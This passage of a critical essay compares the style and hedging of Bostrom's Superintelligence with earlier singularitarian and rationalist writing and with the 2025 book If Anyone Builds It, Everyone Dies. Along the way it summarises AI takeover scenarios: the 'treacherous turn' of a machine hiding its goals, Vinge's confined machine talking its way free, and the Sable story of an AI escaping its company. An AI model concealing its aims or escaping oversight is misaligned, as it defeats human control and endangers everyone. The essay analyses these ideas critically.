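Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", is the only chapter in the book with a question for a title. "Doom" is a word typical of prophecy and headlines, and the question form lets Bostrom use it without asserting that doom is the default. He ends the chapter without answering yes, saying in diplomatic language that scenarios in which a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage "are to be viewed with grave concern" (p. 126). He begins the next chapter with "If we are threatened with existential catastrophe as the default outcome" (p. 127), and the "if" lets him discuss remedies without having settled the question.

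Bostrom's humour often comes from describing something monstrous politely. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy eventually works out that it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which is "something assured to delight the sponsor immensely" (p. 119). In a note about disloyal staff, Bostrom gives the name Dr. T. R. Eason, a pun on "treason", to an imaginary technician who creeps into the office at night and changes the machine's goal from serving humanity to serving himself (p. 282).

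Some of the jokes are meant to make an argument easier to accept. A colleague of Bostrom's likes to say that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important "and that he didn't" (p. 255). Bostrom thinks the remark is harsh but partly right. He argues that a discovery is valuable because we get it earlier than we otherwise would, so if superintelligent machines will soon answer the deep questions anyway, gifted people should work on making the machines safe first (pp. 255–256). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes this argument look shrewd. But Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so the mathematicians who did that work had hardly been wasting their time.

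Bostrom still writes like this. He says on his website that people could have used the years since the book to prepare but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips".

### Good-story bias

Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for our tendency to overestimate the likelihood of futures that would make good plots and underestimate that of dull ones. A film needs characters who can do something about their situation, so its machines announce their intentions, attack too early and leave a weakness for the hero to find. Someone who has seen many films like that, and none in which everyone dies suddenly without knowing why, may come to think the first kind of future is more likely. But the number of films depends on what audiences will pay to watch, so it isn't good evidence of how likely that future is.

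In chapter 6, Bostrom assumes that the machine will not adopt "a plan so stupid that even we present-day humans can foresee" its failure, and he points out that this excludes many science-fiction stories that end in human triumph (p. 96). In a note, he adds that a rational machine might still take a gamble with poor odds if it had no better option (pp. 277–278).

Bostrom tells the story of a machine takeover in the manner of a project plan (pp. 95–99), with a diagram and four numbered phases under headings such as "Pre-criticality phase". A box gives Yudkowsky's version of the scenario, also in numbered steps. The story has no named characters, dates or places, and no dialogue. Most of the verbs come with "may", "might" or "could". The sentence about human extinction lists people alongside their equipment: the machine eliminates "the human species and any automatic systems humans have created"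 that might resist it (p. 97). Bostrom also warns readers not to fix on the details, which he calls "unknowable and intended for illustration only".

This flatness follows from good-story bias in two ways. If people believe a future more readily because it is exciting, a writer who makes it exciting wins their agreement for a bad reason. And in the future Bostrom has in mind, people do nothing that could affect the result, so he has no scenes to write.

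Bostrom doesn't entirely escape the bias. He calls the moment when an apparently obedient machine becomes strong enough to show its real goals "the treacherous turn" (p. 118). A servant who hides his intentions, gathers strength in secret and then strikes is a very old plot. Bostrom ends his imagined account of the years of reassuring progress before that moment with "And so we boldly go—into the whirling knives" (p. 118).

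A slow transition with many competing projects would make a worse film, so by Bostrom's own principle we should suspect that we underrate its probability. The principle doesn't establish by how much, though, and dullness doesn't make a scenario probable. The principle only gives us a reason to ignore a story's appeal when judging its probability, so the judgement has to rest on the arguments about speed and power in chapters 4 and 5.

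### Where the dryness stops

"The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" comes before the preface and is less than a page and a half long. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide that life would be easier if they had an owl to help them. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame one. Pastus, the elder-bird, replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough and that they can think about taming later. The flock flies off to look for an egg, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, afraid that the others will come back with an egg before they have an answer.

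The opening fable explains in a few lines of dialogue why people must solve the control problem in advance, a point that takes Bostrom several paragraphs in chapter 9. He hasn't yet defined any terms. The fable also includes a good objection to his own project, since the sparrows who stay behind find taming very difficult "in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". Because "it is not known how the story ends", Bostrom can open with a story about possible extinction without making a forecast. He dedicates the book to the sparrow Scronkfinkle and his followers.

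The fable is a poor guide to Bostrom's argument because readers already know that owls eat small birds, whereas he has to argue at length that a superintelligence would be dangerous to people. The fable also suggests the wrong reason for the danger. An owl is dangerous to sparrows because it preys on them, but Bostrom's machines are supposed to be dangerous without any desire to prey on us.

The phrase "Disneyland without children" comes from chapter 11 (p. 173), which is about a world with many competing machines instead of one dominant one. Bostrom worries that competition there might favour minds that are efficient but not conscious. The result could be an advanced society, full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no one has any experiences. He first calls this society "in a sense" uninhabited, then calls it "A Disneyland without children"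 in a sentence with no verb.

In this future, companies compete and production rises, without any machine attacking anyone, until there is nobody for whom any of it is good. This outcome has even less of a plot than the takeover in chapter 6, so good-story bias would lead people to overlook it. It is hard to care about the absence of consciousness when it is described abstractly, but most people can picture an amusement park's rides running empty and see at once that the park has lost its purpose.

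The image persuades only readers who already think that value requires someone to enjoy it. Someone who believed that great knowledge or complexity was good in itself might be content with this society, and Bostrom gives no argument against that view here. He is more careful just before the image, writing that "most of us would perhaps" give such strange minds moral weight only if they could be conscious (p. 173).

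Bostrom's strongest image comes in the last section of the book. He writes that, faced with an intelligence explosion, we are "like small children playing with a bomb" (p. 259), and that we can hear a faint ticking if we hold it to our ear. One child might have the sense to put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adults. He adds that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button" out of curiosity.

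The argument rests partly on the number of projects. If twenty projects each have an independent 5% chance of pressing the button, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, even though each is fairly sensible. But Bostrom goes further and says the chances that everyone will put the bomb down "seem almost negligible", which is firmer than most of his claims in chapter 8.

The image isn't quite consistent. A ticking bomb will go off even if nobody presses a button, but superintelligence will arrive only if people build it. The ticking also fits badly with the preface, where Bostrom denies that his argument depends on an imminent breakthrough, and on the page after the image he has to add that the explosion might be "many decades off" (p. 260). A bomb is also useless to children, whereas he thinks a superintelligence could do enormous good. He partly repairs this by comparing the proper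 attitude to preparing for a difficult exam "that will either realize our dreams or obliterate them" (p. 259).

Bostrom spends more than 250 pages on what might happen and what people could do about it before he tells readers, in the bomb passage, how they ought to feel. The heavily hedged conditionals in those earlier pages are unlikely to make anyone change careers. In the bomb passage, he says that excitement is out of place, fear is closer, and the most suitable attitude is "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can". The passage also includes readers in the situation, as some of the children, which the takeover scenario never does.

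### Everyone's death as one term

Bostrom keeps the book's dry manner in a recent paper on the timing of superintelligence, where he treats everyone's death as one term in a calculation. He reasoned similarly in chapter 14 of the book, where he weighs the longer lives that people now alive might gain, under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed" (p. 245).

To illustrate such a calculation with invented numbers, suppose that a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 with a friendly one, and that building it has a probability *p* of immediately killing all eight billion people. The calculation represents those deaths only as *p*. Building it gives a person an average of 1,000 × (1 − *p*) more years, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 96%. Someone who cared only about the expected number of years would therefore accept a 95% risk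 of immediate death.

This version leaves out the option of waiting a few years while researchers make the machine safer, and it values a person's nine-hundredth year of life as much as the coming year. It also counts only people who already exist. If the 10⁵⁸ possible lives of Box 7 are included, lowering *p* by one percentage point is worth 10⁵⁶ lives, and almost any delay that achieves it is justified. Both calculations are equally calm in tone, but their recommendations differ because they count different people.

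## The same claims in singularitarian and rationalist writing

Three of the main claims in *Superintelligence* were in print long before the book came out in 2014: machine intelligence could explode, an AI could destroy people without wishing them harm, and an immense future depends on what happens. I. J. Good published the first in 1965, and most of the people who later took it up belonged to one of two overlapping groups. Singularitarian writers of the 1990s and 2000s announced the singularity, welcomed it or tried to steer it. Rationalist writers gathered from about 2006 around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the blog LessWrong, and were at least as interested in errors in human reasoning as in machines. Yudkowsky belongs to both groups, so he argued for much the same claims in several styles.

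### Intelligence that explodes

Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He was writing for computer specialists, in the series *Advances in Computers*, and wanted them to build one. He also offered a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, which he thought would help.

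Bostrom quotes the paper's famous paragraph (p. 4), in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The paragraph is 89 words long and has one booster, "unquestionably", and no hedges. Good was certain about what would follow from such a machine but unsure about the date and the engineering. In lines collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thinks it "more probable than not" that someone will build the machine in the twentieth century, and "fairly probable" that it will need to be "ultraparallel".

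Bostrom's version is "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive" (p. 65). "Likely" is the better word because Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. A machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better than itself, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first.

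Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom quotes this condition, but organism.earth ends the sentence just before it. Good later took the condition more seriously. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his earlier paper should be "extinction".

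Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, then published it in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

Vinge is less certain in the paper itself. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that readers can check. He also describes how it might never come. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe. If so, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, progress in chips would level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". He hedges less about the consequences. His two paragraphs on the runaway contain three hedges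 in 217 words, or about 14 per thousand. That is roughly half the rate at the opening of Bostrom's chapter 8 and close to Hyland's average for biology articles, though the count is too small to support a firm conclusion.

Vinge wanted his audience to work on what he called intelligence amplification, or using computers to make people cleverer. He suggested, for example, letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer than building an AI, but he admitted that he couldn't show it was.

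Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), recommending the essay to "all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". He offered them an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He warned readers in the disclaimer under his signature that he wasn't telling them everything he knew.

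Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the start of the essay into her blog. Yudkowsky begins with computing speed, which doubles every two years. He then corrects this to every two years of work, and finally to every two subjective years of work. Once AIs do the research, faster computers mean faster researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years:

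2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the argument becomes a differential equation, with *S* for speed and *k* for a constant:

d*S*/d*t* = *kS*²

Yudkowsky's argument has the same form as Bostrom's takeoff formula when recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, and it reaches infinity in a little under three years. Anyone on a transhumanist mailing list could have read this case of Bostrom's differential equations eighteen years earlier, in a dozen short lines. The weak assumption, which Yudkowsky hid well, is that research depends only on thinking, so nobody ever waits for an experiment to finish or a factory to open.

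He also gave a date, 2021, and wrote, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Papworth replied with an old joke about exponential growth. There were 170 Elvis impersonators in 1957 and at least 85,000 by the time she wrote, so by 2019 they would make up a third of the world's population. Those figures actually project to about half a million impersonators, but the joke doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Bostrom evidently wanted to avoid this kind of reply when he wrote that his case didn't rely on fitting curves.

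Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* relies heavily on the same claims. He wrote for the general public and set the singularity at 2045. His readers had little to do except live long enough to see it, and he had recently co-written a book of health advice to help them. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that he expected any singularity to suffer from "frequent outages and terrible customer service". He didn't worry about it mainly because there were vastly easier questions to answer first.

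By 2008 Yudkowsky had become more careful about the same argument. In the rationalist essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asks how the pace of chip improvement would change if Intel's engineers had to work on much older computers, or had ones ten years ahead of their time. He says that he doesn't work at Intel and can't really answer, but he guesses that the pace would change little, perhaps to a doubling every seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen, because he doesn't think computing power is what holds the engineers back. He argues that faster computers produce an explosion only when the researchers themselves run on them. The 1996 essay describes the same mechanism, but here he admits how little he knows and gives an estimate that an engineer could dispute.

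The essay was part of a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the argument as a book. "Foom" is the sound of an AI suddenly taking off. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, whereas Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy. Bostrom covers the same disagreement in chapters 4 and 5, where he uses the term "fast takeoff" instead of "foom".

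Rationalists also told the story to beginners as a parable. *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter in an online book by Luke Muehlhauser, casts the reader as a disembodied spirit who watches the universe for nine billion years and finds it "worse than Seinfeld". Then a molecule in a pool copies itself, and the spirit's partner wonders "if this will lead to squirrels". *What is the Singularity Summit*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, starts with a similar molecule in a tide pool. The post advertised a conference that October, and its author wanted something to show to "smart people who haven't heard of the intelligence explosion".

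Bostrom starts chapter 1 in much the same way, with our ancestors "swinging from the branches in the African canopy" a few million years ago (p. 1). In all three versions, a long past in which little happens makes a sudden change seem less strange. Bostrom leaves out the dialogue and adds growth rates.

### Destruction without malice

Vinge complained that Good hadn't pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. The kind of machine Good described, Vinge wrote, would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Bostrom makes a similar comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends on people.

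Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them, and Vinge argues that over several years the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This is a good argument against casually assuming that confinement will work, but it doesn't show that confinement must fail, because the masters could refuse all advice.

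Vinge then asks how bad the "Post-Human era" could be and answers, "Well ... pretty bad." He considers physical extinction possible, but doesn't think it is the most frightening possibility. He imagines minds of human quality built into larger systems, some with a single-minded dedication that would put them "in a mental hospital in our era". He compares how machines might treat people to the different ways people treat animals. This is close to the idea that machines might be indifferent to us, but Vinge doesn't explain what they would want or why that would be bad for us.

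Yudkowsky took up this question in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which he addressed to "the academic and futurist communities", asking them for comments and for tax-deductible donations to the Singularity Institute. He spent a chapter arguing that it is a mistake to expect an AI to be selfish, vengeful or rebellious, because people got those traits from evolution. He found this mostly reassuring, but he thought an indifferent AI would still be dangerous. Since an AI wouldn't be kind by nature either, he thought its designers would have to make it want to learn what is good.

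The document contains an early version of Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, in which an AI that has to solve the hypothesis "converts the entire Solar System into computing substrate, exterminating humanity along the way". Yudkowsky gives this example to an imaginary sceptic, who argues that no short definition of friendliness will do. Yudkowsky replies that the story frightens us only because everyone in the audience can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. He adds that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood the complicated judgement people use to recognise this, they might not need to compromise on the design.

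In 2014 Bostrom uses the same scenario as a warning. He writes that "the harm comes from the hardware and infrastructure created to achieve this result" (p. 123). He also argues against relying on a machine's understanding alone, since it may know exactly what people meant and not care (p. 121). Yudkowsky had already seen this difficulty. He distinguished an AI that makes friendly decisions, one that can learn to make them, and one that wants to learn, and he considered the last of these the problem unique to the field. The two men mostly agree about the machine, but Yudkowsky writes of "exterminating humanity" where Bostrom writes of "the harm".

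Their names for failures differ in a similar way. Yudkowsky uses "Subgoal Stomp" for a machine pursuing a means at the expense of the end it was supposed to serve, and he titles a section on safety precautions "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" and "infrastructure profusion". Yudkowsky's names are easier to remember and at least as clear, but they sound like jokes among programmers, and a philosophy professor might have hesitated to use them.

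Kurzweil was less worried about indifference. He thought that future machines would be human even if they weren't biological, because people would merge with them and our own civilisation would produce them. Bostrom attacks this assumption by comparing the brains of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill.

Yudkowsky wrote his most quoted sentence on the subject, that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, in a 2008 chapter for an Oxford volume. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, an essay from around the same time, he describes the universe as indifferent too. He uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. In principle, someone could build a thinking being out of such cells. He asks whether you could then torture it, or whether a just God would reach in and alter the transistors in your computer.

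If nobody intervenes from outside, whatever the rules produce will happen, however terrible it is. The same would be true of our own universe, even if the result were human extinction. The essay gives no reason to think that AI in particular is dangerous. It asks readers to give up the comfortable feeling that something will prevent the worst, and because it addresses them directly, they find it hard to deny having that feeling. Bostrom rarely asks for anything so personal before page 259, where he compares humans to children playing with a bomb.

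### The size of the future

Vinge couldn't decide whether the immense future would be good. At best, people would become their own successors and live as long as they could make the universe last. But a mind that never grew would start to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might eventually have nothing in common with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era wouldn't fit our ideas of good and evil, which makes it hard to tell readers how much they stand to lose.

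In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky states flatly that "what is at stake in Friendly AI is, simply, the future of humanity." A few pages later he reasons about the stakes quite carefully, comparing an AI that runs a city's traffic and could kill a few million drivers and pedestrians with one that has advanced nanotechnology and could kill billions. Since 0.1% of six billion is six million, someone who went by the arithmetic alone would care as much about a 0.1% chance of the second disaster as about the certainty of the first. Yudkowsky says he isn't a strict utilitarian, but he thinks the calculation shows why we should consider stakes as well as probabilities.

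Yudkowsky also explains why an engineer should plan for a scenario that a forecaster finds extreme. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue makes a cautious assumption by supposing that half as many people as expected will use it. The bridge's engineer makes one by supposing that ten times as many will, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. This gives people a reason to prepare for a sudden takeoff even if they don't think one is likely. Yudkowsky then weakens the effect by saying that he thinks it is the most likely scenario.

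Kurzweil makes the largest claim, that in the last of his epochs human intelligence will spread outward until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe. He calls this the universe's destiny, which would leave readers little to do except look forward to it.

In "Value is Fragile", a LessWrong essay from January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a vast future could easily be worthless. Unless it inherits human values in detail, he writes, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". His best example is boredom. A civilisation that kept every other human value but lost the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. The example shows convincingly that losing one value can ruin the rest, but not how likely designers are to lose one, and Yudkowsky writes "will" without adding "probably".

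Bostrom makes the same point after his calculation of 10⁵⁸ lives, when he says we must "make sure these truly are tears of joy" (p. 103). He gives numbers and asks readers to agree only that it matters whether 10⁵⁸ people are happy. Yudkowsky flatly stated a stronger claim, that nearly every future without human values is empty.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the practical question of which values to pass on to an AI. He presented the paper as an update for people who already followed his theory. He expected the information to stay fairly current until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", and added in brackets that the insight took only two days. He also warned readers to beware of things that are fun to argue about. Bostrom's discussion of the proposal includes a subsection headed "Some explications" (p. 212).

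### Numbers, biases and parables

Singularitarian writers mostly expressed doubt about a whole text at once. Yudkowsky gave his documents software-style version numbers. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the resources and actions needed to bring the singularity about, but by version 1.0.10 it had a note at the top declaring much of it obsolete. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the work "a series of educated guesses" and regretted writing it for people who already knew the issues well enough to have taken a position. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled finding Vinge's idea in a library book, knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life, and then getting large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong.

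He was admirably quick to admit mistakes. But a reader in 1996 couldn't tell which sentences to distrust, and his admission two years later came too late to help. Bostrom likewise says that much of his book is "probably wrong" (p. viii) without saying there which parts, although he also hedges individual sentences.

Rationalist writers developed stricter rules for doubt. In "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities" (January 2008), Yudkowsky argues that nobody should be completely certain of anything. He converts probabilities into odds, so 50% becomes 1 to 1, 99% becomes 99 to 1, and 99.99% becomes 9,999 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds, so going from 99% to 99.99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 99%. Certainty would be infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach.

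By this rule, Good should not have written "unquestionably". Bostrom's paperclip machine follows the rule, and keeps checking its count because it is never certain the count is right (p. 124). But the rule forbids only certainty, so a rationalist may still say he is 99% sure of something alarming. He is supposed to state the confidence he really has, even where a philosopher would soften the claim out of politeness or habit. Readers used to academic manners can easily mistake this for arrogance.

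Rationalist writers also gave reasoning errors names, mostly taken from psychology. In "Scope Insensitivity" (2007), Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to picture one miserable bird and base their answer on that. If our feelings barely change between 2,000 birds and 200,000, they won't be much help with a number like 10⁵⁸. Bostrom's image of oceans of teardrops seems meant to get round this bias, whereas Yudkowsky prefers to name it and tell readers to multiply.

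People can also use the name of a bias to dismiss an objection. Someone who doubts that the future is as large or as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks may have a good reason, but others may be tempted to call him scope-insensitive instead of addressing it. Aaronson described the difficulty more modestly, saying that after two years of reading Overcoming Bias, he still didn't know how to "uncompute" himself and predict the future with perfect calm.

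Yudkowsky wrote these essays partly because he had found it hard to explain the danger of AI to people who, in his view, reasoned badly. He therefore asked readers to improve their thinking before drawing conclusions about machines. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the same claim more formally, in a style much closer to Bostrom's. It starts from Good's paragraph, describes the explosion as a matter of "cognitive reinvestment", and ends by calling the subject an open problem.

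### Four features compared

| Text | Hedging | Classification and notes | Vocabulary | Tone toward disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | on dates and engineering, none on the explosion | a technical theory of the brain | "ultraintelligent machine" | confident, with one proviso about control |
| Vinge, 1993 | some, less on the consequences | four routes, two grades of superhumanity, 30 annotated sources | "the Singularity", "Post-Human" | frank and rueful |
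| Yudkowsky, 1996 | very little | a short series of doublings | "Singularity", "Transhuman" | impatient for the singularity to arrive |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | on assumptions, and on the document as a whole | tables of assumptions, a list of questions and answers, a 46-page glossary | "Friendly AI", "Subgoal Stomp" | brisk and hopeful |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | little | six epochs, more than 100 pages of notes | "Singularitarian" | cheerful, with a chapter on dangers |
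| LessWrong essays, 2007–2009 | numbers and ranges, then flat conclusions | named biases, links to earlier essays | "foom", "paperclip maximizer" | grim, often in parables |
| Bostrom, 2014 | dense, mostly on conditions | classes, tables, 554 endnotes | "takeoff", "malignant failure" | dry, with a few vivid images |

The texts differ least on the second feature. Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks, interfaces between people and computers, and biology. Bostrom's five paths are nearly the same four plus whole brain emulation. Vinge also distinguishes a mind that is only faster from one that is better in kind, which Bostrom calls speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. Vinge's example is a dog's mind, which might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran at very high speed.

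Vinge's notes differ in character from Bostrom's. Nine of Vinge's thirty sources are science fiction, including two of his own stories. In the entry for an idea of Good's that he remembered from the 1960s, Vinge writes, "Help! I can't find the source". The admission is charming and honest, but Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, would probably have cut it.

*Creating Friendly AI* has almost every feature of a scholarly book and defines far more terms than Bostrom does. Its glossary would have been little use to an outsider, though, because most of the terms are Yudkowsky's own. Bostrom also invents terms, but he usually makes them from words that philosophers or engineers already use, so his readers have less to learn before they can disagree with him.

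The texts differ most in tone. Bostrom writes in his preface, "It also looks like we will only get one chance" (p. vii), where "looks like" softens the claim. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the Edge collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), but he also says how everyone ought to feel about it. He writes that having to get anything in AI right on the first try, with all intelligent life at stake, "should properly result in terrified screams".

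### The "arrogance problem"

People inside the movement knew that its manner put others off. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director of the Singularity Institute, published a LessWrong post called "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem". He had just written about how rationality had improved his life, and some readers took what he meant as encouragement for boasting. He thought this was part of a larger pattern in which the institute seemed, and perhaps was, too arrogant.

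Muehlhauser quoted a friend who explained how this looked to academic mathematicians. They don't praise their own ability and expect to be judged by their work. Yudkowsky had claimed great mathematical ability but had few technical publications, so mathematicians found him hard to take seriously. The friend also mocked Muehlhauser's boast about how much science everyone at the institute's discussions knew, saying any Caltech student would roll their eyes at it. The friend had put off donating until meeting someone from the institute in person.

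This criticism of manners also has some bearing on the evidence. An outsider who can't follow a technical argument has to judge the author by other signs, and a scientist who overstates his own ability may overstate other things. But modesty is easy to imitate, and it doesn't improve a poor argument. Muehlhauser asked readers for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance, for subjects on which it wasn't arrogant enough, and for advice on what to do.

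Holden Karnofsky was harsher a few months later, in the post that proposed tool AI. He said one reason he didn't recommend donating to the institute was its apparent belief in its own superior rationality, which he thought had little support. The institute prided itself on correcting for bias, so this objection was more serious than a complaint about boasting.

Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser, among others, for "especially detailed comments" on *Superintelligence* (p. ix). The book contains no praise of its author's intelligence, but Bostrom had written that way for years, so the friend's advice probably doesn't explain it.

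In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan introduces his interview with Yudkowsky by saying that he is always astonished by "smart people who believe things I find preposterous". He gives as another example the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan adds that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, didn't go well because he had made a wrong assumption.

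### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue for essentially the same conclusion as chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, in short chapters for the general public, with hardly any hedges.

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if any group on Earth builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Bostrom's equivalent is that the outcome "could easily" be extinction (p. 116). Both claims are conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that anyone will build the machine, or when, and their claim doesn't cover one built with a different technique. But they treat extinction as certain if the condition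 is met.

They defend this by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Likewise, they claim to know how a contest with a superintelligence would end without knowing how it would unfold. The distinction is sound, and it answers critics who demand every detail of the catastrophe. But the melting is easy to predict because people have seen ice melt many times. The prediction about superintelligence has to rest on argument alone, since nobody has observed one.

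*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the old rationalist devices. Most chapters open with a parable, including one about intelligent birds who care deeply that the number of stones in a nest is prime, and who can't understand why aliens wouldn't. The middle of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from its company and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details are invented. Readers who want replies to objections can follow a code at the end of each chapter to a website, which serves some of the same purposes as Bostrom's endnotes.

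Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for much more than Bostrom did. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere by treaty and to enforce the ban even at the risk of war. As a cautious threshold, they suggest that nobody should be free to run more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They urge ordinary readers to press their politicians and join protests. Such demands are hard to combine with hedges like "might perhaps". Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still support a treaty, but a warning that "this could go badly" is a weak way to rally protesters.

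Reviewers disagreed about whether the directness was a strength. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* thought it very readable but its argument fatally flawed. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, and Adam Becker, in the *Atlantic*, found it condescending and shallow.

Some of the most useful criticism came from people close to the movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, liked much of the book but thought the story of Sable read like needlessly dramatic science fiction. Bostrom's principle of good-story bias implies that readers should trust the story less because it is dramatic, and the drama may also have put off readers who were already suspicious. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book's case depends on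 a sudden leap in machine ability, which the book does little to argue for. Bostrom had devoted a chapter to this leap, which Good had said would "unquestionably" happen.

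## Academic writing on the same claims before 2014

Before 2014, people discussed superintelligent machines in academic writing as well as on mailing lists and blogs. Bostrom had been writing about them academically for sixteen years. By 2013 a philosophy journal had devoted two issues to the singularity, and the scientific publisher Springer had published a 441-page volume on it. The register of *Superintelligence* was therefore less new than many of its readers may have thought.

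### A forecast without a warning

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) begins much as page 22 of the book does, by defining superintelligence and saying what the definition leaves open. It also rules out some things, such as the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. That August, Bostrom posted nearly the same definition to the Extropians' mailing list in *FAQ* (1998), so transhumanists knew at least this piece of analytic prose long before Oxford University Press printed it.

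Most of the paper is an estimate of when computers will match the brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10¹⁷. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴ by working out what a computer needs to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. (An IBM machine passed Moravec's figure by 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript.) Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain to copy its methods, but he called this "a wild guess".

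Like *Superintelligence*, the paper includes a definition, ranges and notes, but it expresses hardly any of the book's alarm. Bostrom calls it "a contentious topic" whether people can guarantee that such machines will do no harm. He expects development to continue even without a guarantee, partly because some people don't regard the gradual displacement of humans by machines as "necessarily a bad outcome".

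In the abstract, Bostrom says he will outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive by about 2033. Ten years later, he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against. He put the probability of arrival by that date below 50%. Few readers are likely to have noticed the hedge in the abstract. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, by contrast, he warns readers that the text contains qualifiers.

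### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks in a grid, by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The box for risks that are both global and terminal contains only an X, and these are the existential risks. He then divides them into four classes:

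- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
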